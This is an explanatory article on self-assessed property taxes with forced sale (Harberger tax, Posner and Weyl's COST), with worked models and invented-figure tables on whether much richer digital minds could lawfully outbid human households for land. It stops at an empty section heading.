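# Self-assessed property taxes with forced sale, and human land in an economy of digital minds

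## The tax, its origins and the question about digital minds

A self-assessed tax with forced sale is a property tax in which the owner, rather than a government assessor, sets the taxable value. The owner enters a price in a public register, pays a fixed percentage of it each year, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Economists usually call it a Harberger tax, after the American economist Arnold Harberger, who described a version of it in the 1960s. The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl later built a theory of ownership on it and called it the common ownership self-assessed tax (COST).

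Supporters like the tax because it quickly moves property to whoever will pay most for it. But the highest bidders might be digital minds, which are minds that run on computers, whether emulated human brains or AI systems. If digital minds became richer and faster than biological humans, could they use the tax to steadily and lawfully acquire humans' land and energy?

### How the tax works

Under the rules in Posner and Weyl's *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (2017), everyone lists what they own, with a price for each entry, in a register called the cadaster. Owners may change a price at any time, and the tax accrues on the current price. They may list things that belong together, such as the panels of a triptych, as one entry with one price. Anyone who notices that something is missing from the register may take it for free, or report it and collect a bounty.

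In an invented example with a tax rate of 2.5% a year, an owner would willingly sell her house for as little as $380,000 (her acceptance price). In January she declares $400,000, so she owes $10,000 a year in tax. At the end of August, a buyer who thinks the house is worth $450,000 finds the entry. He pays a non-refundable 1%, or $4,000, to freeze the price while he inspects the house, so that she can't raise it once she knows someone is interested. Then he pays the $400,000. She has paid about $6,667 in tax over the eight months and cannot refuse the sale, though Posner and Weyl would give her a few months to move out. The buyer now has to declare his own price. If he declares $450,000, he owes $11,250 a year, and anyone can buy the house from him at that price.

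If she had cared more about staying, she could have declared $600,000 and paid $15,000 a year, and this buyer would have gone away. Declaring a higher price gives an owner more protection from a forced sale in exchange for more tax.

### The holdout problem and the two efficiencies

Under ordinary ownership these two people might never have reached a deal. The owner knows that she would take $380,000, but she does not know what the buyer would pay. She guesses too high, asks for $480,000, and he walks away, although any price between $380,000 and $450,000 would have left both of them better off. Economists call this the holdout problem. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure between one seller and one buyer can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the thing more than the seller does. The result holds when the seller may always refuse and the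 two are not certain beforehand that the buyer values it more.

Posner and Weyl's clearest real example is an internet address. A small firm called DeltaComm registered delta.com in 1993 and could not agree on a price with Delta Airlines, whose customers kept arriving at DeltaComm's website looking for tickets. DeltaComm sold the name to a third company, Delta Financial. The airline sued and ended up with the name after four years. Posner and Weyl reckon the transfer would have taken a minute if the name had been listed in a register with a declared price. Land assembly is the classic example of this kind of problem, because the last owner to sell can hold out for a high price from a developer who needs twenty adjoining plots.

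It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary homes. Posner and Weyl call every owner a monopolist, but they also quote the property scholar Merrill, who replies that monopolies are troubling only when they confer market power, and someone selling a standard house on a street of similar houses has little. Posner and Weyl answer that the problem is always a matter of degree. That seems right, but it implies that the case for the tax is weaker for a family home than for a radio frequency or the last plot on a building site.

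Allocative efficiency and investment efficiency conflict here. Allocative efficiency means that property is in the hands of whoever would pay most for it. Investment efficiency means that owners make every improvement that is worth more than it costs. William Vickrey, the economist who founded modern auction theory, showed that the public could achieve allocative efficiency by owning everything and auctioning off temporary use. If a government auctioned one-year leases on apartments, each apartment would always go to the tenant who would pay most. But no tenant would paint the walls, since she would have to outbid everyone else for the nicer apartment the following year. Private owners look after their property but hold out for a higher price, so it may not go to whoever would pay most.

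The tax falls somewhere between these arrangements, depending on the rate. Posner and Weyl give the example of an asset that lasts one year and is worth $100,000. By spending $75,000, the owner can raise its value to $200,000, both for herself and for any buyer. At a tax rate of 30%, the extra $100,000 of declared value adds $30,000 to her tax. She would keep $70,000 of the gain, less than she spent, so she does not invest. At 10% she would keep $90,000, so she invests.

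The drawback of the lower rate is that it leaves owners freer to declare more than their acceptance price. Posner and Weyl argue that the tradeoff is still worthwhile, because the losses from holding out and from reduced investment both grow with the square of the distortion. Suppose that 30% of properties would efficiently change hands each year (the turnover rate). A 30% tax would then remove the whole markup over the acceptance price, and a 10% tax would remove about a third of it. The remaining markup would do (2/3)², or 4/9, of the original harm, so the 10% tax would eliminate 5/9 of the damage from holding out. It would do only (1/3)², or 1/9, as much damage to investment as the 30% tax. Considering only these two effects, they give roughly 2.5% a year as the best rate for houses, factories and natural resources.

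Allocative efficiency means that an asset goes to whoever would pay most for it, and that depends on both how much people want it and how much money they have. Among buyers of similar wealth, the highest bid is a fair guide to who has most use for a house. If one bidder is a thousand times richer than the other, the bids mostly reflect the difference in wealth.

Posner and Weyl acknowledge that people who hold property under this system are no longer owners in the usual sense, and call them "lessees" from society. Lawyers describe ownership as including a right to use a thing and a right to exclude others from it, and the tax transfers part of each to the public. The public takes a share of the use value through the tax, about a third at a 2.5% rate by their figures. The holder can exclude only those who do not pay the declared price, so she has "a special kind of lease that terminates when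 a higher value user appears." The government has a small role, keeping the register, collecting the tax and applying a rate. A lessee's security therefore depends on her own declared price and on who else is bidding.

### From a revenue device to a system of ownership

Harberger had a more modest aim. At a conference in Santiago in December 1962, he discussed how to tax farms and houses in countries whose tax offices were too weak to value them. Harberger (1965), in *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America*, proposed that owners declare values themselves, that the declarations be public, and that owners have to sell to any bidder who offered about 20% more. He thought this "simple and essentially foolproof." Lawyers disliked forcing people to sell, but Harberger replied that an owner who had named a price he would accept had no reason to refuse 20% more.

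Saying that the owner could have declared a higher value is a good reply to someone who understated it to save tax, but not to someone who could not afford the tax on the true value. Most of the worry about digital minds starts with owners in the second position.

The 20% margin matters less than it might seem. In *Conditional Harberger Tax Games*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, accepted a reader's point that a scheme with a 20% margin and a 20% higher tax rate is mathematically the same as one with no margin. The owner pays the same tax for the same protection in both.

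The idea predates Harberger. Hanson traces it to ancient Rome, and the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen proposed a version at the start of the twentieth century. Strasma (1965) published on the same idea in the same year as Harberger, in *Market-enforced self-assessment for real-estate taxes*. Nicolaus Tideman developed the idea in 1969, and Daniel Holland and William Vaughn published an early critical evaluation that year. Saul Levmore extended it to tort and other areas of law in 1982. According to Posner and Weyl, Harberger and Levmore still saw it mainly as a way to raise revenue.

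The purpose of the tax changed when Weyl and Zhang (2016), in *Ownership of the Means of Production*, proposed it as a way to balance efficient allocation against investment, with publicly owned natural resources as their leading case. Posner and Weyl (2016), in *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, a draft of the 2017 article, applied it to radio spectrum, corporations and land. The published version describes a hypothetical stranger who scans a parked car, pays its declared price by phone and drives off in it. Posner and Weyl's book *Radical Markets* (2018) presented the proposal to a general audience.

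Reviewers disagreed about the tax. A review from the Independent Institute called it the book's most sweeping proposal. David Henderson, at Econlib, found the property chapter "absolutely horrific." Hanson thought the tax was the best idea in the book, and in his review, *Radical Markets*, he judged it ready to use for land.

### Digital minds as buyers

None of these writers was thinking of unusual buyers such as digital minds. An emulated brain, or "em" in Hanson's term, would be a software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. An AI system need not be modelled on anyone. It does not matter here whether either is conscious, only whether it can hold money and use it to pursue aims, in its own name or through a company.

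Such buyers differ from humans in three ways. They can be copied, so one successful investor could become ten thousand for the price of the hardware. They can run fast. In *Em City By Combo Auction* Hanson guesses that ems would speed up until doubling an em's speed much more than doubled its computing cost. A mind running 1,440 times faster than a human would do a day's thinking in one minute. Such buyers might also come to hold a great deal of wealth, because copies working at that speed could earn and save, though any figure for how much would be a forecast.

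Meanwhile, human incomes may fall. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), two economists at the University of Virginia, consider machines that can do virtually all economically valuable work, and warn that revenue from taxes on labour may erode just when the need for redistribution is greatest. A government in that position would have an obvious reason to tax property instead, so it might adopt this tax when households were least able to pay it.

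The worry also assumes that the law still holds, which many people who think about superintelligence doubt. In *Dos Capital*, a post that gathers reactions to the idea that human wealth would keep its value, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares relying on property rights to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. If he is right, the details of a property tax hardly matter. The question here is what could happen even if every digital mind obeys the law.

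Hanson has come closest to joining the two subjects. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) proposes auctions for land use, and in his post on em cities, ems bid for volume, power and cooling. In *Yay Stability Rents*, he recounts how a design problem in those auctions led him to something very similar to the tax, and how a colleague then pointed him to Posner and Weyl. But ems do not bid for land that humans live on in either post, and his review of *Radical Markets* does not mention ems.

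The missing pieces turn up in his readers' comments. One reader of the em city post is reminded of the novel *Accelerando*, in which humans are "simply outbid for real estate." Another, under the book review, objects that a rich owner's declared price will sit close to her acceptance price while a poor owner's can fall far below it, because she can declare only what she can pay tax on. A third has worked on games that use the tax and reports that many of them broke down, mostly because of very wealthy players (he gives no data). A short search turned up no published work that puts these pieces together. The argument seems to join two separate literatures, though someone may well have made it already. It has four steps:

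1. Digital minds become much richer than most biological humans, and some of them want land and energy that humans hold. (See "Whether digital minds would be richer and want human land and energy".)
2. A household that wants to stay must therefore declare a far higher price than before, and fast buyers watching the register soon find any price that is too low. (See "How an owner chooses the declared price" and "What fast buyers can do with a public register of prices".)
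3. The tax on that price outgrows the household's means. The household has to settle for its highest affordable price, the largest declared price whose yearly tax it can pay. (See "How long a household can afford to keep its land".)
4. A digital mind pays the declared price and the household moves out. Nobody has broken the law. (See "What a forced seller is paid and what the money does not replace".)

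Factors outside the chain could also break it. If the government returned the revenue as a dividend, households could afford to declare higher prices ("Who receives the tax revenue and who sets the rate"). Exemptions for homes or limits on buyers might prevent the sale ("Rules on what can be taken and who may buy"). The historical evidence comes entirely from human buyers ("What happened where declared prices have been used").

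In the house example, again with invented figures, suppose that a digital mind would pay $4 million for the site. To keep it, the owner must declare more than that and pay over $100,000 a year in tax. If she can spare $20,000 a year, the highest price she can afford to declare is $800,000, and the digital mind buys at that price. That is more than twice what she would once have accepted, so it is fair to ask what she has lost.

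If the digital minds want only her site, she probably loses little, because she can buy a similar house nearby and keep the difference. A forced sale leaves the seller worse off only when the declared price is below her acceptance price. But if digital minds are bidding $4 million for every house in the region, $800,000 no longer buys her a comparable home. Her acceptance price has risen with the bids, while her highest affordable price has stayed the same. The harm therefore depends heavily on how much land digital minds would want, as well as on how rich they would be.

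## How an owner chooses the declared price

A higher declared price earns the owner more if someone buys her property, but it also raises her tax whether or not anyone does. Her best price depends on how likely a buyer is to appear and how much he might pay. Weyl and Zhang derive it in a short model, which can also be used to calculate what happens when buyers become ten times richer.

### One owner and one buyer

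The model covers a single period with one owner and one possible buyer. The asset has a common value η, the same for everyone, which the owner can raise by spending money on improvements. Each person also gets a personal value from the asset. The owner knows her own, γ, but knows only the probability of each value the buyer might have. She invests, declares a price, and pays the tax rate τ times that price. The buyer then buys the asset at that price if it is worth more to him. She owes the full tax even if he buys.

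Leave improvements aside for the moment and set η to zero, so that γ is the owner's acceptance price. When she picks a price she is also picking a chance of sale, because fewer buyers will pay a higher price. Call that chance q, and call the price that produces it M(q). With probability q she receives M(q), otherwise she keeps something worth γ, and in both cases she pays τM(q). On average she ends up with

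qM(q) + (1 − q)γ − τM(q)

which rearranges to

(M(q) − γ)(q − τ) + γ(1 − τ).

She can't change the last term, so she chooses the q that maximizes (M(q) − γ)(q − τ). Weyl and Zhang interpret this product as the profit of a trader who sells a fraction q of the asset to buyers and buys a fraction τ of it from the government, both at the price she declares. She gains from a price above her own value if she sells more than she buys, and from a price below it if she buys more than she sells.

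Their theorem compares the tax rate with the chance that the buyer values the asset more than the owner does:

- If the two are equal, she declares exactly γ.
- If the tax rate is lower, she declares more than γ.
- If the tax rate is higher, she declares no more than γ, and usually less.

Suppose the tax rate τ is 20%, and the chance of sale q is also 20% when she declares her true value γ. If she declares γ, then M(q) − γ is zero and so is the product (q − τ)(M(q) − γ). If she declares more, q drops below 20%, so q − τ is negative and M(q) − γ is positive. If she declares less, the signs swap. Either way the product is negative, so she does best by declaring γ.

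The chance of sale at an owner's declared price is always on the same side of the tax rate as the chance of sale at the lowest price she would accept, so officials can apply the theorem using the sales they observe. If 8% of houses sell each year under a 2.5% tax, the typical owner is declaring a price above the lowest she would accept.

*Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* (Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang, 2017) describes the same incentives for a radio licence with a yearly fee of 10% of its declared value, and concludes that the holder will declare roughly the true value. By the theorem, that is right only if there is about a 10% chance each year that someone with a better use for the licence appears.

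### What richer buyers change

The following case is this reference's own calculation from the model, with invented figures. Suppose that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and B, so that a price p sells with probability 1 − p/B. The owner's best price and the resulting chance of sale are then

p = (B(1 − τ) + γ)/2

q = (1 + τ − γ/B)/2.

The table shows the best price to declare for an owner whose house is worth $800,000 to her. It covers three tax rates, first with buyers who might pay up to $1 million and then with buyers who might pay up to $10 million.

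| Most a buyer might pay (B) | Tax rate | Declared price | Chance of sale | Tax owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $850,000 | 15% | $85,000 |
| $1 million | 20% | $800,000 | 20% | $160,000 |
| $1 million | 30% | $750,000 | 25% | $225,000 |
| $10 million | 10% | $4,900,000 | 51% | $490,000 |

One in five buyers from the poorer group values the house at more than $800,000, so the owner declares her true value at a 20% tax, more than that at 10% and less at 30%.

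When the buyers are ten times richer and the tax stays at 10%, she sells more than three times as often, at nearly six times the price. After tax, her average position improves from about $720,000 to about $2.4 million. The chance of sale in this example never goes above 55%, however rich the buyers get, because she raises her price as they get richer. So an owner who can always pay the tax has little to fear from rich buyers. They would take a lot of land from owners like her, but only at prices that would make those owners rich.

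The buyers could still take her house quickly. If she faced the same odds every year, she would have a 12% chance of still owning it after three years, compared with 61% when the buyers were poorer. These figures are only a rough guide, since an owner who expects to face the choice again next year would not pick exactly the same price.

Her windfall also depends on the tax rate staying well below the chance of sale. Against the richer buyers, she would declare her true value of $800,000 at a tax rate of 92%, and would almost certainly lose the house. This is why a rule tying the rate to turnover matters so much (see "Who receives the tax revenue and who sets the rate").

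Owners who are unusually attached to their property do worse in the model. Suppose that buyers might pay up to $1 million, the tax is 10%, and the house is worth $990,000 to its owner. Only one buyer in a hundred values it more than she does, so the efficient chance of sale is 1%, far below the tax rate. She declares $945,000 and runs a 5.5% risk of losing the house for $45,000 less than it is worth to her. She accepts this risk because declaring the full $990,000 would add $4,500 to her tax to avoid an average loss of about $2,500.

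Weyl and Zhang find the same pattern when they simulate a whole market. The owners with the highest values set prices below those values and sometimes lose the asset to someone who values it less. Weyl and Zhang still expect "very few regretful sales" at sensible tax rates, because most owners would ask for more than the lowest price they would accept. That may well be true on average, but in a housing market the owners who regret selling would be the people who most want to stay.

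They also consider an auction in which several buyers compete and the owner's declared price is the minimum bid. With enough bidders the best tax rate falls to zero, because competition gets the asset to a high bidder whatever minimum the owner sets. The rate can rise before it falls. If each bidder has a 20% chance of valuing the house more than its owner does, their formula for the allocatively efficient rate gives 20% with one bidder, 41% with five, 27% with ten and less than 1% with thirty (the figures are again this reference's own). If thousands of digital minds wanted the same ordinary house, there would be little holdout for the tax to correct.

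### Improvements, and why the best rate is below turnover

Weyl and Zhang's general rule is that an owner improves her property until c′(η) = 1 − τ, where c′(η) is the cost of adding one more dollar of common value and τ is the tax rate. She will spend up to 90 cents to add a dollar at a 10% tax, and up to 70 cents at 30%. The $75,000 improvement in Posner and Weyl's example costs 75 cents per dollar added, so the owner makes it at any rate below 25%.

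The same rule helps explain why a tax rate below the turnover rate does best. A small tax prevents improvements that were barely worth making, while the sales it brings about go to buyers who value the asset well above what the owner would accept.

For the $800,000 house with the poorer buyers, this reference calculates that the owner's overpricing costs society $5,000 on average when there is no tax, because it turns away some buyers who value the house more than she does. A 10% tax reduces the loss by three quarters, to $1,250, and a 20% tax eliminates it. At 30% the loss is $1,250 again, because she sells to some buyers who value the house less than she does.

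The longer an improvement takes to pay off, the larger the share of its value the tax takes. An owner whose improvement pays off t years later has paid tax on it t + 1 times by then, so she keeps only (1 − τ) to the power t + 1 of its value. If it pays off after ten years, she keeps about 76% at a 2.5% tax and 31% at 10%. This matters for land and energy, because a drained field or a new power plant can take many years to repay its cost.

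How much an owner will spend on an improvement depends on whether it is valuable to everyone or only to her. She will spend up to 1 − q dollars to add a dollar of purely personal value, such as a garden laid out to her own taste, because there is a probability q that she will not be there to enjoy it. In the worked case that is 85 cents with ordinary buyers and 49 cents with rich ones. Weyl and Zhang regard this as efficient, because a personal improvement is wasted if its owner leaves. They expect that people would grow less attached to their possessions, and point out that Buddhist thinkers have long objected to such attachments, but people who have lived in the same house for decades may not welcome this change.

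Critics also worry that owners would damage their own property to put buyers off. Weyl and Zhang reply that most owners would declare more than the lowest price they would accept and hope to sell, so they would want buyers to like the asset. This reply does not apply to an attached owner who has declared less than the house is worth to her, because she would prefer that buyers liked it less.

A government that could measure improvements might subsidise them directly and charge a higher tax. But it would then need assessors to value the improvements, and the tax was meant to make assessors unnecessary.

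### The published rates

To estimate actual rates, Weyl and Zhang extend the model to many periods, and the theorem still holds. A new buyer arrives in each period, and the owner compares the price with the value of keeping the asset, including future taxes and chances to sell.

They choose the model's inputs to match existing markets. Without the tax, 5% of assets change hands each year, roughly the rate for American factories. Houses sell about once every 13 years, or nearly 8% a year. The standard deviation of what buyers would pay is 20% of the average, in line with studies of auctions for highway contracts and oil rights. In the baseline case, improvements account for 40% of an asset's value, a figure they take from research on the effects of secure property rights.

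The results depend heavily on how much of an asset's value comes from improvements. They also depend on whether the owner's personal value for the asset fades gradually, as a company's might for an oil lease, or drops suddenly, as a family's does for its home when it decides to move. The gains are increases in the total value that assets produce, compared with ordinary private ownership.

| Share of value from improvements | Best yearly rate and gain, gradual fading | Best yearly rate and gain, sudden drops |
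|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6%, gain 8.7% | 5.4%, gain 5.6% |
| 10% | 6.3%, gain 7.4% | 4.6%, gain 4.8% |
| 40% | 3.5%, gain 4.1% | 2.9%, gain 2.7% |
| 70% | 2.0%, gain 1.5% | 1.5%, gain 1.0% |

The familiar 2.5% tax rate is a rule of thumb, equal to half of the 5% turnover rate. In the baseline case it produces a gain of 3.9%, close to the best possible, and in every case in the table it achieves at least three quarters of the possible gain. Weyl and Zhang estimate that applying the tax to all capital would be worth roughly 1% of GDP a year. They think it suits business assets better than homes, because no single rate works well for both a family that has decided to move and one that means to stay.

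These gains come from a simulation, and none of its inputs comes from a market where the tax was in force. The inputs also don't allow for very unequal buyers. With a standard deviation of 20%, someone willing to pay ten times the average would essentially never turn up.

The calibration also gives a rate of about 7% a year as the best for allocative efficiency alone. This rate does not account for lost improvements or the benefits of spending the revenue.

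Posner and Weyl recommend a rate above 2.5%, likely 5% to 10% a year for most assets. They argue that the government could make up for some of the investment the tax discourages by using the revenue to cut other taxes on capital or pay for public goods, and that new technology might also raise the best rate. Weyl and Zhang's calibration does not test either argument, since it largely leaves out the revenue. For radio spectrum, Milgrom and colleagues suggest 10% to 20% a year.

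### What changed in the published article

The journal version of *Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2022) drops both the 2.5% figure and the declared price. The working paper, first posted in 2016 (Weyl and Zhang, 2016), still had owners name their own price when it was revised in January 2018. The June 2021 manuscript (Weyl and Zhang, 2021) uses a regular auction instead, and its abstract is almost word for word that of the journal article.

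In the auction version, the government takes back a fraction τ of the licence each period, and the holder bids against everyone else. If she wins, she pays τ times the second-highest bid and keeps the licence. If she loses, she receives 1 − τ times the second-highest bid. Under these rules she never gains by bidding below her true value, however high the rate, so an attached owner has no reason to gamble on a low bid. She can still be outbid and lose the licence for only part of the price.

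A single numerical example replaces the detailed calibration. In it, the best rate is about 34% per period and the gain is about 2%. Weyl and Zhang describe these numbers as illustrative and do not say how long a period is, so the 34% can't be compared with 2.5% a year. They prove that under fairly mild conditions the best rate is always above zero and below 100%. They also find that it tends to be lower when new users face large setup costs and when investments take a long time to pay off, both of which apply to homes.

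An appendix compares the auction with the original tax. At the same rate, both discourage improvements equally, but the declared price does more to stop owners from asking too much. With a declared price, however, the best rate differs from owner to owner, and a rate that is too high makes the allocation worse. The 2.5% rate and the 4% gain rest on the 2016 working paper, while the published theory concerns licences for public resources such as spectrum and fisheries, so neither figure is a settled estimate for houses.

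### Assumptions that matter for households

Weyl and Zhang assume that owners are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. By this reference's own reasoning, a cautious owner would declare a price closer to her acceptance price, γ, as long as money can make up for the loss of the house. If she is asking for more than γ, the bad outcome is that nobody buys, so caution leads her to ask for less. If she is asking for less than γ, the bad outcome is a sale, so she asks for more. In the worked case, a cautious owner facing rich buyers would declare less than $4.9 million.

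They also assume that the owner knows what buyers are likely to pay and that next year's buyers will resemble this year's. Neither would be true if digital minds were getting richer every year. Suppose that the owner in the worked case still expects buyers with at most $1 million to spend, when some would now pay up to $10 million. She declares $850,000 and has a 91.5% chance of losing the house at that price. If she had known about the new buyers, she would have declared $4.9 million. She can correct the mistake only if she learns about them before one of them finds her entry in the register (see "What fast buyers can do with a public register of prices").

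Finally, the owner in the model can always pay the tax, whatever price she declares. Weyl and Zhang mention shortage of cash as one reason the tax may suit housing less well, but they do not model it. In the worked case, holding out for $4.9 million costs $490,000 in tax on a house worth $800,000 to its owner. Very few people who live in such a house could pay that even once.

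## How long a household can afford to keep its land

A household must pay the tax from its wages, pension or savings, which limits the price it can declare. The figures below are this reference's calculations from invented inputs, except where a source is cited beside them.

### The highest affordable price

A household that can spend at most y a year on the tax can declare a price of at most y/τ, where τ is the tax rate. The owner in the earlier house example, with $20,000 a year to spare, could declare up to $800,000 at a 2.5% rate, but only about $286,000 at 7% and $200,000 at 10%.

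The formula leaves out what the home is worth to the people in it. Suppose an owner would refuse any offer below $2 million for the house her grandparents built. If she has $20,000 a year for the tax and the rate is 2.5%, she can declare a value of at most $800,000, and a buyer can take the house at that price. Economists distinguish the price someone would accept for a thing she already has from the price she would pay to get it. Only the second is limited by her income. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017), describes the tax as an attempt to make people who value things by the first standard live by the second.

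### What buyers would offer

To keep her home, the owner has to declare more than buyers would pay. The tax itself lowers their bids, because whoever buys the land has to pay it too. Suppose that the land would be worth R a year to a buyer, indefinitely, and that he could earn a return of r on his money elsewhere. The most he would pay is the price V at which the land, after tax, earns him the same return:

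R − τV = rV, so V = R/(r + τ).

In *Optimal Taxation of Assets* (2021), Tideman and Mecherikunnel derive the same formula for any tax proportional to an asset's value. If r is 5% and R is $30,000, the land sells for $600,000 without a tax, $400,000 with a 2.5% tax and $250,000 with a 7% tax.

A household that wants to stay must declare at least V and pay τ times V, so staying costs it

R·τ/(r + τ) a year.

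At r = 5%, the yearly cost is a third of R at a 2.5% tax and 58% of R at a 7% tax. Posner and Weyl give close figures of about a third of the use value at 2.5% and about 60% of capital income at 7%. A higher tax rate makes land cheaper to buy but more expensive to keep. At very high rates the yearly cost approaches R, and the household is in effect renting its land from the public.

### A district with rising bids

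The table shows what happens in a hypothetical district as R doubles three times, with r at 5%. The plots are identical, and each has one household that owns its home. The amounts that households can spend on the tax are spread evenly from $0 to $40,000 a year, and there are enough rich buyers to bid on every plot. (The section "Whether digital minds would be richer and want human land and energy" discusses whether there would be.)

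| Yearly value to buyers (R) | Bid at a 2.5% tax | Cannot stay | Bid at a 7% tax | Cannot stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $200,000 | 12.5% | $125,000 | 22% |
| $30,000 | $400,000 | 25% | $250,000 | 44% |
| $60,000 | $800,000 | 50% | $500,000 | 88% |
| $120,000 | $1,600,000 | 100% | $1,000,000 | 100% |

Human buyers could easily bid as much as the first row assumes, so the tax would push out the poorest households even if digital minds never arrived. As bids rise, households leave in order of their budgets, poorest first, however attached they are to their homes. The richest household can keep its land until R reaches $120,000 at the lower rate, or about $69,000 at the higher one.

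### How fast it happens

If household budgets grew as fast as R, the shares in the table would never change. What matters is the gap between the two growth rates. Starting from R = $15,000, and with budgets that keep the same spread as they grow, the district would last this long:

| R outgrows budgets by | Half cannot stay, 2.5% tax | Nobody can stay, 2.5% tax | Half cannot stay, 7% tax | Nobody can stay, 7% tax |
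|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 69 years | 104 years | 41 years | 76 years |
| 5% a year | 28 years | 42 years | 17 years | 30 years |
| 20% a year | 7 years | 10 years | 4 years | 8 years |

With a gap of 2%, families have two or three generations to adjust, but with a gap of 20%, the district empties within about a decade. The gap would be wider if wages fell while R rose. A dividend that rose with R could close it (see "Who receives the tax revenue and who sets the rate").

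These figures assume that buyers value the land only by its current yield. A buyer who expects R to grow at rate g forever will pay R/(r + τ − g). If g is 3%, staying costs 56% of R instead of 33% at a 2.5% tax, and 78% instead of 58% at a 7% tax.

Land rent cannot grow quickly forever, but even a decade of expected growth could force out many more households. Suppose buyers believe that R will climb steadily from $15,000 to about $111,000 over ten years and then level off. At a 2.5% tax, they would bid about $1 million for land that yields $15,000 a year. Keeping it would cost nearly $25,000 a year, and 62% of the district's households could not afford to stay, instead of 12.5%. Households might therefore have to leave years before the land became as productive as buyers expected.

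High interest rates could work in the other direction. If digital minds could earn 20% a year by building more computers, and nobody expected R to grow, a buyer would offer only R/0.225. Staying would cost 11% of R, and at R = $60,000 only 17% of the district would have to leave, instead of half. An economy that makes digital minds rich quickly might therefore keep land cheap for a while, because they would have better uses for their money. The effect depends on how far r would exceed g, which nobody knows.

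### Posner and Weyl's replies

Posner and Weyl consider people who are attached to a property but lack the cash to protect it. They doubt that such attachments are common and, like Weyl and Zhang, expect them to become rarer. Fennell, in *Property Attachments*, a law professor's 2019 response to *Radical Markets*, grants that some experimental evidence suggests people become less attached to things they know they might lose. But she doubts that existing ties to homes will loosen until people have a good substitute, such as an assured place in the same community. Even a household with no sentimental ties still needs somewhere to live.

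Posner and Weyl also argue that the tax would make homes easier to buy, because prices would fall to between a quarter and a half of their current level. This would help the nearly 40% of American families who rent. If a 10% tax lowered prices by two thirds, the yearly payment would be a little over 3% of a home's original value, compared with about 6% for the mortgage and property tax on a typical house today.

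The arithmetic is right and agrees with the formula at r = 5%. But whatever the tax rate, holding land costs R a year once the buyer counts both the tax and the interest on the purchase price. The tax turns part of the purchase price into a yearly charge, which helps a newcomer without savings. A household that has already paid for its home gets no such help and still owes the yearly charge.

Growth also erodes the benefit. With a 10% tax, the price returns to its original level once R has tripled, and the yearly bill is then 10% of that level, up from 3%.

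**Insurance.** Posner and Weyl suggest that private firms could pay the tax for people who have a house but little cash, in exchange for a share of the gain when the house sells. Suppose R is $60,000, the tax rate is 2.5%, and a household can pay $10,000 a year. It must declare a value of $800,000 and owes $20,000 a year in tax, so the firm pays the other $10,000. At 5% interest, the firm's claim takes 33 years to reach the value of the house. If the tax rate is 7%, it takes only 14 years.

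Rising bids don't necessarily shorten that time, because the firm can lend against the house's growing value. If everyone expects R to grow at 5% a year, the claim in the 2.5% case takes about 43 years to catch up with the price. A household with this kind of credit could therefore stay for decades even as buyers kept getting richer. But when the claim caught up, the family would leave with nothing, though it could have left with almost the full price in the first year. Posner and Weyl accept that the scheme suits only people who can live with some chance of selling.

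It is also unclear whether people would use it. *Taxing Homeowners Who Won't Borrow* (2024), a working paper from the research network CESifo, uses records on millions of American homeowners whose property taxes rose because their homes had gained value. Those who stayed in their homes spent less and showed signs of financial distress, but they did not borrow against the gain. They cut spending by about the same amount whether or not they had cash available. People might accept a product built for this tax more readily than a second mortgage, but this evidence gives little reason to count on that.

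Posner and Weyl also mention broader insurance against rising local prices. An insurer can cover fires because few houses burn in any year, but a rise in R affects every house at once. If R went from $30,000 to $120,000 at a 2.5% tax, each household's cost of staying would rise by $30,000 a year, and the insurer's liability would be $600,000 per policy.

To meet it, the insurer would need to hold assets that rose in value with R. A household could protect itself in the same way by owning other land and renting it out. For the after-tax rent to cover the tax on its home, that land would need to be worth half as much as its own plot at a 2.5% tax, or 1.4 times as much at 7%. This would work however high R jumped, but the households that most need the protection are the least able to buy the extra land.

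Posner and Weyl say that renters already face the danger of rising prices, yet prices rarely force them out. On cost alone, a household under the tax is better placed than a tenant. When annual rent R is $60,000, a tenant pays all of it, which is more than anyone in the district can spend, while a household under a 2.5% tax pays $20,000.

Tenants are more secure in the short run, however. Fennell points out that a landlord cannot interrupt a tenant's possession during the lease, even by selling the building. The 2017 article's proposal would partly address this by letting owners reserve a period of up to a year or two in which someone could buy the property but not take possession, provided that the owner did not lower the declared price in the meantime. That gives about as much security as a short lease, which would not be enough for the mother in Fennell's example, who wants to stay until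 her five-year-old finishes school.

The comparison with renting also assumes that rents can't far outpace tenants' incomes, which is true now because tenants bid mostly against each other for homes. If much richer bidders entered the market, that limit would disappear.

Something similar has happened in mobile home parks, where residents own their homes but rent the ground. Greg (2025) describes it in *Mobile Home Parks, Harberger Auctions, and The Hold-Up Problem*, an essay for the land-tax newsletter Progress and Poverty. Investment firms have bought parks and raised the rents, by 44% in one case. Moving a home costs more than $10,000, so residents who cannot pay have to leave their homes behind.

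### The same district without the tax

If the district had ordinary ownership and no property tax, R could rise to $120,000 and nobody would have to leave. Lawyers call the usual form of American land ownership the fee simple. Wyman (2017), in *In Defense of the Fee Simple*, argues that its main value is a perpetual right to decide whether to sell, which protects owners from other people's whims. The government can still take land for public use.

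Land would still change hands, though. If houses kept selling about once every 13 years, all were equally likely to sell, and digital minds outbid humans for each one, digital minds would own about 80% of the district after twenty years. That estimate is probably too high, because owners who couldn't afford another home nearby would be reluctant to sell. Ordinary ownership protects people who already own land and want to stay. It does much less for their tenants, who must pay the full R, or for their children, who would need $2.4 million for a plot when R is $120,000. A 2.5% tax would lower the price to $1.6 million, which their children probably couldn't afford either.

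Wyman also argues that critics of the fee simple have not shown that much land is in the wrong hands, that the fee simple is to blame, or that replacing it would be worth the cost. The first would be easier to show if buyers were much richer, at least by the usual economic measure. If a household values its plot at $20,000 a year and someone else values it at $120,000, letting the household keep it looks like a large waste. The efficiency case for forced sales would therefore look strongest when households were least able to prevent them.

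### The same district with an assessed land tax

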